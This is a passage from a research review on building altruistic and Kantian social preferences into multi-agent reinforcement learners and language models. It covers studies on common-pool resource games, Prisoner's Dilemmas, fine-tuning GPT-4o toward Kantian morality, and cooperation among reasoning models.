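In *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020) gave each agent a preferred split of reward between itself and others, expressed as an angle. At 0° the agent gets everything, at 45° it gets as much as the others on average, and at 90° the others get everything. The agent learns from its own reward minus a penalty for the gap between the actual and preferred angles. Unlike the mixed reward above, this penalty depends only on how the agents split the reward, so it stays the same if everyone's reward doubles.

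Each population had 30 agents, which played in groups of five for episodes of 1,000 steps. In HarvestPatch, apples regrow only near uneaten apples, so eating the last apple in a patch destroys the patch. In Cleanup, apples stop growing unless an agent leaves the orchard to clean a river, which earns that agent nothing. For each game, McKee and colleagues trained 12 populations in which all agents had the same angle and 80 in which the angles varied around an average. The table gives results for five types of population. Equality is 1 when all agents get the same amount and close to 0 when one agent gets everything.

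| Population | HarvestPatch: total reward | Equality | Cleanup: total reward | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All at 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| All at 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, average 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

Uniformly altruistic populations collected a lot of reward, but a few agents got most of it. Every agent preferred the others to have the reward, but some had to collect it, so a few specialised in eating apples while the rest worked for them. The median agent got more reward in mixed populations than in uniform ones, with 27.8 against 15.8 in HarvestPatch and 14.4 against 4.2 in Cleanup.

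McKee and colleagues attribute the benefit to the diversity of preferences. However, they trained no uniform population at 75°, so the best mixed populations differed from the uniform ones in average angle as well as spread. At 45°, the only average the two kinds shared, the mixed populations collected slightly more, but results varied widely between runs. Among the mixed populations, a wider spread slightly raised the median in HarvestPatch when the average angle was high, and had no clear effect in Cleanup. The benefit may therefore come largely from agents being less than fully altruistic.

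### When learners miss their own objective

Xu and colleagues, whose altruists maximise logarithms of rewards, trained seven agents in Cleanup. Each agent divides another agent's gain by the total the other agent currently expects to earn. An extra apple for an agent that expects 2 therefore counts five times as much as one for an agent that expects 10.

With α = 1, the group collected about 120 apples per episode. The group that learned from the plain sum of rewards collected about 40, and only two of its seven agents harvested at all. A group that maximised the total would have collected at least as many apples as any other, so these agents either failed to learn what the sum favours or settled into behaviour where no agent could raise the total by changing its own actions alone. Their poor result is therefore not evidence against the sum as an objective. Xu and colleagues explain that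 each agent received the others' rewards whatever it did, which made its own contribution hard to detect.

The logarithmic altruists had a milder version of the same problem. Under the main algorithm, agents with α = 0.7 collected the most apples, while those with α = 1 collected the fewest and shared them least equally. The α = 0.7 agents therefore almost certainly did better even on the objective that the α = 1 agents were trained to maximize. A designer who cares only about the group may thus find it useful to train agents with a weight below 1. At α = 0.2 the harvest fell, which Xu and colleagues attribute to agents being less inclined to coordinate on cleaning. These results come from one game with fairly plentiful apples, and Xu and colleagues have no proof that their algorithms converge.

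### Changing the balance during training

With a fixed α, an agent balances its own return against the others' in the same way whether it is ahead of them or behind. Kim and Sycara (2025), in *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment*, make the balance depend on the agent's position. Each agent estimates two adjustments to its policy, one to raise its own return and one to raise the group's average. If the two are compatible, the agent uses a fixed mixture of them. If they conflict, an agent that earns less than the average makes the selfish adjustment, minus the part that would lower the average. An agent that earns more than the average makes the group's adjustment, minus the part that would lower its own return.

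In one test, two agents collect coins. Any coin is worth 1 to whoever takes it, but taking a coin of the other agent's colour costs that agent 2. Fifteen out of sixteen coins are green, so the total is highest when the green agent gets nearly everything. The other tests used versions of Cleanup and Harvest with four agents, two of which started closer to the apples. Equality was:

| What the agents maximise | Coins | Cleanup | Harvest |
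|---|---|---|---|
| Own return | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.86 |
| Group average | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.82 |
| Fixed mixture | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| Mixture with the conflict rule | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.91 |

In Cleanup, the last group earned about as much on average as agents that maximised the group average. In the coin game and Cleanup, most of the improvement in equality came from using a mixture, and the conflict rule added a little more. Kim and Sycara still had to choose the mixture for each game, giving the group average a weight of 0.5 in the coin game, 0.7 in Cleanup and 0.8 in Harvest. These weights convert to α of about 0.33, 0.37 and 0.50.

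Kim and Sycara prove that all agents' returns eventually become equal if conflicts keep recurring, but they acknowledge that this may not happen in practice. They also prove that a small enough adjustment by an agent lowers neither its own return nor the group's. But the proof covers only one agent's adjustment at a time, and the other agents' adjustments can still lower that agent's return.

### Caring about others without seeing their rewards

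These methods use other agents' rewards, which are available in a simulation but rarely outside one. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) let agents see during training what the others observe and do, but not the others' rewards. Each agent learns to predict its own reward and then estimates what it would have received in another agent's place.

They tested this with benevolent agents, which value the others' average outcome, and with inequity-averse agents, which dislike being ahead of others or behind them. In Cleanup with five agents, the results were:

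| Agents | Total apples | Apples for the poorest agent |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 248 | 5 |
| Benevolent, true rewards | 1,530 | 0 |
| Benevolent, own estimates | 1,286 | 83 |
| Inequity-averse, true rewards | 964 | 96 |
| Inequity-averse, own estimates | 1,353 | 252 |

Benevolent agents that saw the true rewards collected the most apples, but the two poorest agents did 96% of the cleaning. The benevolent agents in the third row shared more evenly because they used their estimates to weight policy updates instead of adding them to the reward. When Mohamed and colleagues had benevolent agents add the estimates to the reward, the group collected 1,512 apples and the poorest agent got nothing.

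The inequity-averse agents in the last row also estimated what the others were about to earn. Without this estimate, an agent that has just cleaned the river looks poor, although apples will soon grow for it. Agents that dislike being ahead may then stop eating. The estimate failed when agents could see only part of the map, and cooperation collapsed.

In another game, Escape Room, three of five agents must each lose 1 to hold a lever so that the other two can leave and gain 10 each. The successful groups reached the maximum total of 17, but the same three agents took the loss every time. When the agents kept a record across episodes and gave less weight to their own gains if they had been ahead, the poorest agent's average rose from −1 to 1.27, while the total fell to 13.1.

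A third game, Commons Harvest, is a poor test of social preferences. Benevolent agents that saw the true rewards collected 657 apples, but one of the seven agents took about 560 of them. Control agents that ignored one another and learned from a rescaled version of their own rewards scored best on a welfare measure that penalises inequality. Rescaling gives an agent no reason to care about the others, so the improvement must come from easier learning.

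The estimates also assume that agents value the same things. When two of the five agents in Cleanup valued apples twice as much as the others, those two ate about as many apples as the other three, whichever method the group used. Agents with access to the true rewards did not give the two more apples either.

### Kant-Q: learning only from common actions

Bharadwaj, Gujar and Narahari (2026), in *Kant-Q*, built a learner that looks for the action it would want everyone to take. They know of no earlier learning algorithm built explicitly around this question. Kant-Q modifies Q-learning, in which an agent keeps a table of estimates. Each entry Q(s, a) estimates the discounted reward from taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards. After each step, the agent moves the entry it has just used towards

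reward + δ·(highest estimate in the next state),

where δ is the discount factor. If other agents are learning too, the same action can bring a different reward from one week of training to the next, so the estimates may never settle.

A Kant-Q agent also learns after each step whether all the agents chose the same action, and it updates its table only if they did. It never sees the others' rewards or individual actions.

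This rule turns the game into a single-agent problem. In a symmetric game, the expected reward and the next state after a matched step depend only on the current state and the common action. The agent's updates are therefore the same as if its choice of action determined everyone's. The other agents affect how often matches occur, but not the average value of a match.

Standard results for single-agent Q-learning then apply. If the agents keep matching on every action in every state, and the updates shrink at a suitable rate, all their tables converge to the same values. Choosing the best action in the table is a simple Kantian equilibrium, a concept that Bharadwaj and colleagues extend from one-shot games to games with changing states. If each state has a single best common action, all the agents eventually favour it.

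In the running Prisoner's Dilemma example with δ = 0.9, cooperating together forever is worth 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30. Defecting together once and then cooperating is worth 1 + 0.9 × 30 = 28. The values in the table converge to these two numbers, so the agent cooperates. The temptation payoff of 5 never enters the table because an agent gets it only when the two actions differ.

Bharadwaj and colleagues found that after 300,000 steps, Kant-Q agents always cooperated and selfish Q-learners always defected. Agents that learned from the team's average reward also always cooperated, so this test can't distinguish a Kantian objective from a group objective.

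### The Kant-Q fishery

The larger test uses a fishery that other researchers designed for language models. Each month, every agent requests between 0 and 50 tons of fish. The remaining stock then doubles, up to 20 tons per agent. From a full lake, each agent can take 10 tons a month indefinitely, or 120 tons a year. If the agents request more than the lake holds, they empty it and it collapses. After a million training steps, the agents fished for up to 12 months:

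| Agents | Number | Months survived | Tons each | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kant-Q, shared exploration | 5 | 12 | 120 | 1.00 |
| | 200 | 12 | 120 | 1.00 |
| Kant-Q, independent exploration | 5 | 5.4 | 50 | 0.95 |
| | 200 | 1 | 20 | 0.61 |
| Selfish Q-learning | 5 | 1 | 20 | 0.90 |
| | 200 | 1 | 20 | 0.87 |
| Team's average reward, 10% random actions | 5 | 12 | 113 | 0.70 |
| | 200 | 1 | 20 | 0.74 |
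| Team's average reward, 50% random actions | 5 | 12 | 2 | 0.84 |
| | 200 | 5.4 | 48 | 0.59 |

With independent exploration, Kant-Q failed because the agents almost never all chose the same action. Half the time, each agent picked at random from eight actions. If no agent currently favours a given action, the chance that all five agents choose it is (0.5/8)⁵, or about one in a million. For 200 agents, the chance is less than 1 in 10²⁴⁰.

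Shared exploration avoids this problem. Before training, the agents agree on a random seed, the number that starts a random number generator. Each agent runs its own copy of the generator and takes the action it produces, so all the agents take the same random action at every step. They exchange no messages during training, and adding agents barely increases the number of steps they need. After training, each agent follows its own table.

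When agents explore together, however, their actions match at every step, so the matching rule never excludes anything. A selfish Q-learner that explored with the same seed would make exactly the same updates and learn the same restraint. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested the selfish and team learners only with independent exploration. The fishery results therefore show the value of exploring together, while the Prisoner's Dilemma, where agents explored independently, is better evidence for the Kantian rule itself. The rule would matter in the fishery if the agents later learned separately. A selfish learner that tried a larger catch alone could discover that it increases its reward, while a Kant-Q agent would ignore that step.

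Agents that learned from the team's average reward came close to the best result in one case, with five agents and 10% random actions. They caught 113 tons each on average, but some caught much more than others, because the team's average doesn't depend on who gets the fish. With 50% random actions, they caught only 2 tons each, perhaps because they had learned to compensate for one another's random overfishing. Kant-Q's perfect equality follows from its design, because agents that take the same action from a shared state expect the same reward.

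The guarantees require a symmetric game in which all the agents have the same actions, value the common outcomes equally and see the same state. The rule also can't represent a policy such as tit-for-tat, under which two agents follow the same principle but may act differently in the same round. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest universalizing policies instead of actions, but leave this for future work.

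Kant-Q agents are also vulnerable to defectors. Suppose an agent has finished learning in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so that it values cooperation at 30 and defection at 28, and then meets a partner that always defects. When the agent cooperates, the actions don't match, so it doesn't learn from its payoff of 0. When it tries defecting, the actions match, but the update leaves the value of defection at 1 + 0.9 × 30 = 28. The agent therefore keeps cooperating for as long as the partner exploits it.

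### Reading the weight from behaviour

A designer may also want to find out how altruistic an existing agent is, but its behaviour can be ambiguous. For example, a cook who keeps passing ingredients to a colleague may care about the colleague or may just like passing ingredients. If the cook stops when working with someone who doesn't benefit, concern for the colleague is the better explanation.

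In *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025) prove a formal version of this idea. They assume that each agent maximises its own reward plus a weight times the others' average reward, so an agent with a negative weight gains by harming the others. An observer who sees each agent in two sufficiently different groups can recover its weight exactly, and its own rewards up to a constant. The observer needs enough data to know how the agents behave in each group, and the agents must be in a form of equilibrium that allows for some randomness.

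Villin and Dimitrakakis estimated the weights from limited data in randomly generated three-player games. Their best method had an error of 0.024 when it observed several groups and 0.352 when it observed only one, on a scale where random guessing scores 1. They also simulated a kitchen with three slightly antisocial chefs who worked in pairs. After observing all three pairs, the method could build an artificial partner with almost any chosen level of altruism, although none of the chefs was altruistic. A competing method that observed only one pair built partners whose intended altruism did not help the chef and sometimes did harm.

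The simulated agents in these tests fit the assumed formula and gave every partner the same weight. The formula has no Kantian term, so a Kantian agent's restraint would be counted as altruism or as part of the agent's own tastes. The estimate could mispredict the agent's behaviour in games where altruistic and Kantian agents act differently.

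## Can language models be given such preferences, and do they already have them?

Estimating an agent's κ requires choices that altruism, envy and self-interest don't explain equally well. Two economists collected such choices from people playing games, and other researchers then gave the same games to language models.

### How Kantian are people?

In *Estimating Social Preferences and Kantian Morality in Strategic Interactions*, van Leeuwen and Alger (2023) had 136 participants play 18 two-player games for money. Six were Prisoner's Dilemmas in which the second player sees the first player's choice before moving. Six were trust games, in which the first player can invest and the second then returns some of the proceeds or keeps them. Six were ultimatum games, in which the first player offers an equal or an unequal split and the second can reject an unequal one, leaving both with 10 points.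 Participants planned their moves for both roles because a random draw would decide who moved first. They also stated what they expected others to do.

The researchers assume that a person maximises the expected value of

(1 − κ)·(own payoff) + κ·(own payoff if the partner used the same plan) − envy·(points behind) − guilt·(points ahead),

where envy and guilt are weights like κ.

One of the trust games shows how κ, the weight on Kantian morality, can be separated from the other preference parameters. If the first player doesn't invest, both get 30 points. If the first player invests, the second can give back, so that both get R, or keep the proceeds, which leaves the investor with 10 and the second player with 90. Suppose a participant without envy would give back but expects others to keep. R doesn't affect what this person expects from investing, so neither altruism nor guilt can explain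 why they would invest at R = 70 but not at R = 50. Kantian morality can explain it because it also gives weight to what would happen if everyone used the same plan, in which case investing would bring R instead of 30. Given what the person expects others to do, investing loses 20 points when they move first, which is half the time, so the average loss is 10. The person therefore invests if κ(R − 30) is at least 10(1 − κ), which requires a κ of at least 1/3 at R = 50 but only 1/5 at R = 70.

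Each person's estimates are the values that make their 18 plans most likely, allowing for random error. Among the 112 participants whose estimates were of reasonable size, the medians were 0.11 for envy, 0.18 for guilt and 0.10 for κ. Individual values of κ ranged from −0.16 to 0.72. When van Leeuwen and Alger sorted the participants into two or three types, every type had some Kantian concern. Adding reciprocity to the formula hardly changed the estimates of κ.

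A κ of 0.10 is small. In the donation game, someone with that weight and no other concern for others would help only if the benefit were at least ten times the sacrifice. In the running Prisoner's Dilemma example, they would need a κ of at least 1/2 to cooperate with someone who cooperates.

Universalization seems to affect people's moral judgments as well as their choices. Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020), in *The Logic of Universalization Guides Moral Judgment*, described a fisher who starts using a powerful new hook. The hook does no harm if one person uses it but would empty the lake if many did. People judged the fisher more harshly when many others also wanted the hook, and children showed a similar pattern. People seemed to imagine only those who wanted the hook using it, which differs slightly from the *homo moralis* rule of considering what would happen if everyone did.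 Judging a stranger requires no sacrifice, so these results don't show how large a person's κ is.

### GPT-4o before any special training

In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda, Chen and Hansen gave language models the same 18 games. They mainly used the August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, with 50 separate conversations per game. They also tested two models that OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering, o3-mini (January 2025) and o4-mini (April 2025), which behaved almost identically.

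| | People | GPT-4o | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates when moving first | 30% | 97% | 1% |
| Cooperates with a cooperator | 31% | 98% | 1% |
| Cooperates with a defector | 6% | 2% | 0% |
| Invests | 44% | 97% | 0% |
| Gives back | 33% | 95% | 0% |
| Offers an equal split | 51% | 96% | 2% |
| Accepts an unequal split | 91% | 92% | 100% |

GPT-4o was much more generous than people, but its κ was only about 0.05. Its guilt weight was 0.61, compared with 0.24 for the human participants when the researchers fitted a single set of weights to all of them.

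One of the dilemmas shows why guilt fits GPT-4o's behaviour better. The payoffs are T = 90, R = 45, P = 15 and S = 10, so defecting on a cooperator raises the total from 90 to 100. An agent that maximised the group's total would therefore defect, yet GPT-4o cooperated 90% of the time. Defecting on a cooperator would put it 80 points ahead, and a guilt of 0.61 applied to that lead cuts the value of defecting from 90 to 41, which is less than the 45 from cooperating. At the human level of guilt, defecting is still worth 71, which is more than cooperating.

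These figures don't show that GPT-4o has stable preferences, because they come from instructions that the researchers had rewritten for a machine. With the original human instructions, GPT-4o's cooperation with defectors rose from 2% to 95%. Guilt can't explain that increase, because an agent that cooperates with a defector ends up behind, not ahead. An agent that cooperates with nearly every defector has very different preferences from one that almost never does, although Lu and colleagues describe the behaviour under the two sets of instructions as qualitatively similar.

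The labels are another problem, because cooperating, investing and offering an equal split were all called LEFT in the prompts, so a habit of answering LEFT would look the same as generosity. The trust game prompt also contradicts itself, since LEFT ends the game in the description but RIGHT ends it in the payoffs that follow. GPT-4o's later moves were less uniform, so a habit can't explain everything it did, but swapping the labels would have been a simple way to check for one.

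Following instructions is a more ordinary explanation for the o3-mini results than selfishness, because every model was told to choose whatever it thought would maximise its points. GPT-4o didn't maximise its points, even when a different prompt told it to be purely self-interested. It still cooperated with every cooperator, which a selfish agent would never do. When a prompt asked it to consider what would happen if the other player acted the same way, it almost always cooperated, whatever the payoffs.

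### Training a model to be partly Kantian

Because prompts worked so poorly, Lu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, continuing its training on examples of the behaviour they wanted. They made one "rational" model, meant to be purely selfish, and one "moral" model, meant to have κ = 0.5. Each learned from 400 worked examples. Each example presented a sequential Prisoner's Dilemma with random payoffs, calculated the value of each option step by step and ended with the best plan. In the calculations, the opponent cooperated as often as the human participants had. In four fifths of the examples, another type of agent, such as an altruist, would have chosen differently.

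The researchers then estimated each model's weights from the original 18 games:

| | Envy | Guilt | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, taken together | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| GPT-4o | 0.04 | 0.61 | 0.05 |
| Rational model (target: 0, 0, 0) | −0.03 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Moral model (target: 0, 0, 0.5) | −0.01 | 0.44 | 0.41 |

The moral model came close to its target κ, but it kept most of GPT-4o's guilt, which the training examples did not contain. The rational model's κ moved away from its target of 0, and the model cooperated in all six dilemmas when it moved first, even though it would have earned more by defecting, given its own stated beliefs. The researchers suggest that it had seen too many examples in which cooperating first was the best choice. It may have learned common answers instead of the calculation behind them. The test format made this more likely, because the models had to give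 short, fixed-format replies with no room for the written steps they had learned.

After fine-tuning, the model answered short factual questions about as accurately as before, and its score for resisting attempts to bypass its safety training rose from 0.22 to 0.84.

### Does the moral model act like a Kantian?

The estimate of 0.41 summarises many choices, so working out what a κ of 0.5 implies in each game is a stricter test. Where the answer depends on what others do, the calculations below use how often the human participants made each choice.

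In four of the six sequential dilemmas, a half-Kantian agent should cooperate when it moves first, cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors. The moral model did this every time. In a fifth dilemma, it did the same, although defecting against cooperators would have been very slightly better.

The remaining dilemma has payoffs of 90, 45, 15 and 10. Mutual cooperation gives each player 45, but if exactly one player defects, the two average 50. A Kantian who might move first or second therefore wants exactly one player to defect. At κ = 0.5, the best plan by a narrow margin is to defect when moving first and, when moving second, to do the opposite of what the other player did. Altruism and guilt don't lead to this plan, so the dilemma is a good test for Kantian preferences.

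Lu and colleagues also report results for a moral model without cues about its identity, and they consider the difference small. By the standard of the theory, however, this version does considerably better:

| | κ = 0.5 implies | Moral model | Without identity cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dilemma with 90, 45, 15, 10: cooperates first | No | 90% | 0% |
| Cooperates with a cooperator | No | 32% | 0% |
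| Cooperates with a defector | Yes | 38% | 100% |
| Trust games with R = 50: gives back | No | 65% | 8% |
| Other trust games: gives back | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Ultimatum games: offers an equal split | No | 100% | 100% |
| Accepts an unequal split | Yes | 49% | 86% |

The trust games with R = 50 work as a test because giving back and keeping lead to the same total of 100 points. A player who is equally likely to have either role can expect the same payoff whether everyone gives back or everyone keeps. Universalization therefore favours neither choice, while self-interest favours keeping. The version without identity cues mostly kept the proceeds in these games and always gave back in the others. It was trained only on Prisoner's Dilemmas, so this is the best evidence in the study that a language model can learn a Kantian rule and apply it to a new game.

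The ultimatum games fit the theory worst. Every split adds up to 100 points, so if everyone made and accepted unequal offers, each player would still average 50. Universalization therefore again favours neither equal nor unequal offers, and since most people accept unequal offers, self-interest favours making them. The main moral model predicted that others would accept unequal offers only 47% of the time, which could justify its equal offers. The other version also made equal offers, but its prediction of 78% doesn't justify them.

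Rejecting an offer is harder to justify. It lowers the responder's own payoff, and it would lower everyone's if everyone did it. Yet the moral model rejected an offer of 15 points 98% of the time, which left it with only 10. Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2025) show that, with preferences of this general kind, a person rejects a positive offer only out of spite. Moral concern makes a spiteful person reject more offers but can't cause rejection by itself.

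The moral model's estimated envy is about zero, so the fitted formula doesn't reveal any spite. The formula can still allow for the rejections because the model's stated estimate was that 93% of proposers would split equally. Accepting or rejecting then hardly affects the model's expected payoff, so the formula predicts almost random choices. But acceptance actually fell from 67% for the best unequal offer to 2% for the worst. A designer who looked only at the estimated weights would miss this pattern.

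Kantian training may not have caused the rejections, because the rational model accepted only 56% of unequal offers and never accepted the worst one. The option labels may have contributed, because in the training examples NORTH usually meant cooperating with a defector and was usually wrong, while in the ultimatum games it meant accepting the offer.

The same researchers also tested the models on crashes in which a self-driving car must sacrifice either its passengers or a larger number of pedestrians. They asked each model how likely it was to buy a car that saves the most lives. The moral model answered about 66 out of 100 whether the scenario had it travelling with a family member or a coworker. Lu and colleagues attribute this consistency to a Kantian rule, but untuned GPT-4o was almost as consistent, answering 66 with a family member and 71 with a coworker. The rational model answered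 20 and 88. A selfish buyer would want the car that protects its passengers in both cases, since the buyer is one of them, but the rational model put its likelihood of buying that car at 0 and 1.

### What happened when the models set prices

The study's second application is the market with two sellers, where partly Kantian sellers should charge more than selfish ones. The selfish price is 1.47 and the monopoly price is 1.93. The formula gives 1.66 for the estimated κ of 0.41 and 1.71 for κ = 0.5.

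Two copies of the same model set prices for 300 rounds. One prompt emphasised long-run profit, and the other encouraged exploration and pointed out that undercutting a rival increases sales. The average prices over the last 20 rounds were:

| Sellers | Long-run profit prompt | Competitive prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.84 | 1.53 |
| Rational model | 1.73 | 1.48 |
| Moral model | 1.64 | 1.44 |

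Under the first prompt, the moral model's price is close to the predicted one, but the rational model's price is even higher. That does not refute the theory, because patient selfish sellers who meet repeatedly can keep prices high by threatening a price war. The results under the competitive prompt count more against the theory. At a price of 1.44, each moral seller would do better, by its own Kantian standard, if it charged more. Together, the two sellers would earn about 42 if both charged 1.44, compared with 61 if both charged 1.71.

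Lu and colleagues nevertheless call the low price consistent with Kantian preferences that favour outcomes everyone could adopt. That would make sense if the seller also imagined itself as a buyer, but the formula used in training includes only the seller's own profit. The moral model may have learned a general idea of fairness to customers. If so, the result is good for buyers but is not evidence that the model has *homo moralis* preferences.

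The evidence is also limited. Each condition had three runs, and the moral model tended to choose a price and keep it, so its last 20 rounds provide little more information than one round would. The gap of 0.04 between its price and the selfish price could easily be due to chance. The choice of prompt changed prices by 0.20 to 0.31, at least as much as fine-tuning did under either prompt.

The chart captions in the paper label the benchmarks of 44.6 for competition and 67.5 for monopoly as profits per agent, but these are the joint profits of both sellers. One seller's share is about 22 under competition and 34 under monopoly. A seller that earns 30 therefore earns much more than a competitive firm, although the chart makes it look as if it earns less.

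### Training with moral rewards

Reinforcement learning lets a model try actions and rewards the ones the designer wants, rather than giving it worked examples to imitate. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) used this method to fine-tune a small open model, Google's Gemma 2 (2024), on a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. One reward was the sum of both players' payoffs, which makes the model a full altruist (α = 1). Another penalised the model for defecting against an opponent who had just cooperated.

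The moral rewards could make a model unlearn a selfish strategy, and some of what it learned carried over to other simple games. The researchers call the second reward deontological, after the view that some acts are wrong regardless of their consequences. It isn't a Kantian preference in the economists' sense, because it penalizes one kind of act and doesn't depend on what would happen if everyone acted the same way. An agent with this reward can also defect against defectors, so it avoids the exploitation that a fully Kantian agent would suffer.

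A designer could use the same method with a reward for partial altruism or for *homo moralis*. The *homo moralis* reward would need an extra step, because the environment's reward is based on what actually happened, not on what would have happened if both players had acted alike. A program can calculate that hypothetical reward in a game with known payoffs, but in a negotiation between two businesses, someone would first have to decide what acting alike means.

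### One sentence about everyone

Asking a model to universalize takes much less work than retraining it. In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) created GovSim, the fishery in which Kant-Q later learned restraint by trial and error. Five copies of a language model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches privately, see what the others took and then talk. Two other versions use a pasture and a polluted river instead of a lake.

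Most models did badly. The best, GPT-4o, kept the resource going for all 12 months in 53% of runs, while many smaller models exhausted it in the first month. The researchers then added a sentence to each agent's memory saying that the resource would shrink the next month if everyone took more than a stated amount. With this sentence, the resource lasted about four months longer on average, and agents collected 29 more units each.

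The added sentence combines a reminder to think about what everyone does with the exact amount that each agent can safely take. Many of the models couldn't work out that amount themselves. When Piatti and colleagues asked models to choose a catch on their own, none chose a sustainable one more than 30% of the time, and models that were better at calculating the limit also kept the resource going longer. A fair test of universalization would compare the added sentence with one that gave only that amount.

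A later replication offers some evidence on this point. Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, repeated the fishery with three runs per setting:

| Model (year of release) | Months without the sentence | Months with it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (2022) | 1 | 12 |
| Llama-2-7B (2023) | 1 | 1 |
| Mistral-7B (2023) | 1 | 6.7 |
| Llama-3-8B (2024) | 2 | 12 |
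| GPT-4o-mini (2024) | 1 | 12 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 12 | 12 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 12 | 12 |

The GPT-4o row is the most informative because its agents never overfished, with or without the sentence. Without it they were too cautious and caught only 59% of what the lake could sustain, and with it they caught 97%. Learning the exact limit would make restrained agents fish more, but a stronger moral concern would not. GPT-4o-mini's agents emptied the lake in the first month without the sentence, but with it they each took exactly 10 tons every month and seem to have treated the number as a target.

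The sentence also leaves a selfish agent with a reason to overfish, because it describes what happens if every agent takes too much but not if only one does. If four agents take 10 tons and the fifth takes 20, 40 tons remain and double to 80. The fifth agent gains an extra 10 tons, while all five share the smaller stock. The agents' restraint must therefore have had other sources, such as the monthly conversations. In a separate test with four of the models, agents that couldn't talk overused the resource more often. When the researchers added a newcomer whose only goal was its own profit to a group of GPT-4o agents, the share of runs that lasted the full year fell from 53% to 33%.

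Curvo and colleagues also replaced the lake with a shared house where rubbish piles up and the housemates must remove it. They describe the two problems as mathematically equivalent, yet GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3-8B lasted all 12 months in the house without any added sentence. The agents sometimes discussed taking turns, as human housemates do, which they never did at the lake. An agent with a fixed α or κ would treat equivalent problems alike, so these models seem to follow habits tied to familiar situations.

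### Reasoning models and free-riding

Some researchers have found that models trained to reason are less cooperative. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play 15 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens and decided how many to contribute to a common pool. The contributions were multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally. Agents could also choose between a group whose members could reward or punish one another and a group without sanctions. The prompts did not give the agents a goal.

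If all seven join the same group, a contributed token returns 0.23 tokens to each member. A selfish agent contributes nothing, unless it expects sanctions. An altruist contributes without sanctions if 0.23 + α·6·0.23 is at least 1, so α must be at least 0.56. A moralist needs the same κ, because the effects of contributions add up. The results were:

| Model (release) | Average contribution | Decisions to give 5 tokens or fewer |
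|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B (December 2024) | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini (July 2024) | 14.9 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 14.3 | 0% |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 13.7 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort (January 2025) | 12.6 | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% |
| o1-preview (September 2024) | 9.2 | 51% |
| o1-mini (September 2024) | 5.4 | 69% |

All five reasoning models contributed less than the four ordinary ones. But the table doesn't show that reasoning caused this. The two groups also differ in how their developers trained them, and o3-mini contributed more on average when it reasoned more. The results for o1-preview and for o3-mini at high effort each come from a single run.

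High contributions aren't proof of a large α or κ either. Llama-3.3-70B's agents joined the group with sanctions more than 99% of the time, and one explained that a high contribution could raise its own payoff and influence how others rewarded it. A selfish agent that expected rewards could give the same explanation. o1-mini's agents gave more plainly selfish explanations, and some said they contributed nothing in order to maximise their own payoff.

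Tests of newer models don't show whether any of them has Kantian preferences. The models in Affonso's 2026 tests differed widely in how often they cooperated, but an agent may cooperate in a ten-round game because it expects its partner to reciprocate. In 2026, Tewolde and colleagues told the models they tested to maximise their own points, and their one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma was a donation game, in which altruists and moralists make the same choices.

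Games like van Leeuwen and Alger's could distinguish altruists from moralists if the experimenter also varied the labels and the wording. Rewording the instructions alone changed how GPT-4o treated defectors, and nobody has tested how swapping the labels would affect choices in these games.

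## Is there a principled way to choose the weight and the parties it covers?

Designers can use games like van Leeuwen and Alger's to measure the weight an agent already gives to altruism or universalization, but not to decide what that weight should be. The theories support different choices. Selection in evolutionary models favours κ = σ, while the group's total payoff is usually highest at full weight. An agent that meets its own copies may have reason to universalize even if it is selfish.

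### Survival under selection

The theorem behind κ = σ identifies preferences that resist being displaced by newcomers, but such preferences may not benefit anyone the designer cares about. When neighbours compete for the same places, selection can favour a κ of −0.4, which makes an agent accept a loss to harm its neighbour. In Chassang's farming economy, selection favours agents that send no beer to people. A designer who chose κ = σ only because selection favours it would have to accept these objectives too.

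Designers can also influence the conditions of selection. A platform that pairs similar agents raises σ, and Chassang notes that biology constrains how visible animals' preferences are, while designers can choose this for AI.

An objective's survival still matters, because it does no good once no agent has it. Chassang argues that a principle that disadvantages its followers may last longer if they relax it when conditions are bad than if they obey it unconditionally and die out. This argument helps a designer decide how firmly an agent should pursue an objective, but the objective itself needs some other justification.

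### Why stop short of full weight?

If only the total payoff matters and all agents follow the same rule, agents with any α below 1 will pass up some chances to raise it. For example, an agent with α = 0.5 won't give up 1 point to give another agent 1.5. If each user is equally likely to be on the giving or the receiving side, this refusal lowers every user's average payoff by 0.25 points.

A designer who prefers a partial weight therefore needs a further reason for choosing it. One option is to use the smallest weight that makes cooperation an equilibrium, so that the user gives up no more than cooperation requires. But this weight is 2/3 in the running Prisoner's Dilemma example, 1/2 in the milder version and about 0.06 in Apt and Schäfer's ten-player version, so the rule doesn't give a single weight for an agent that will play many different games.

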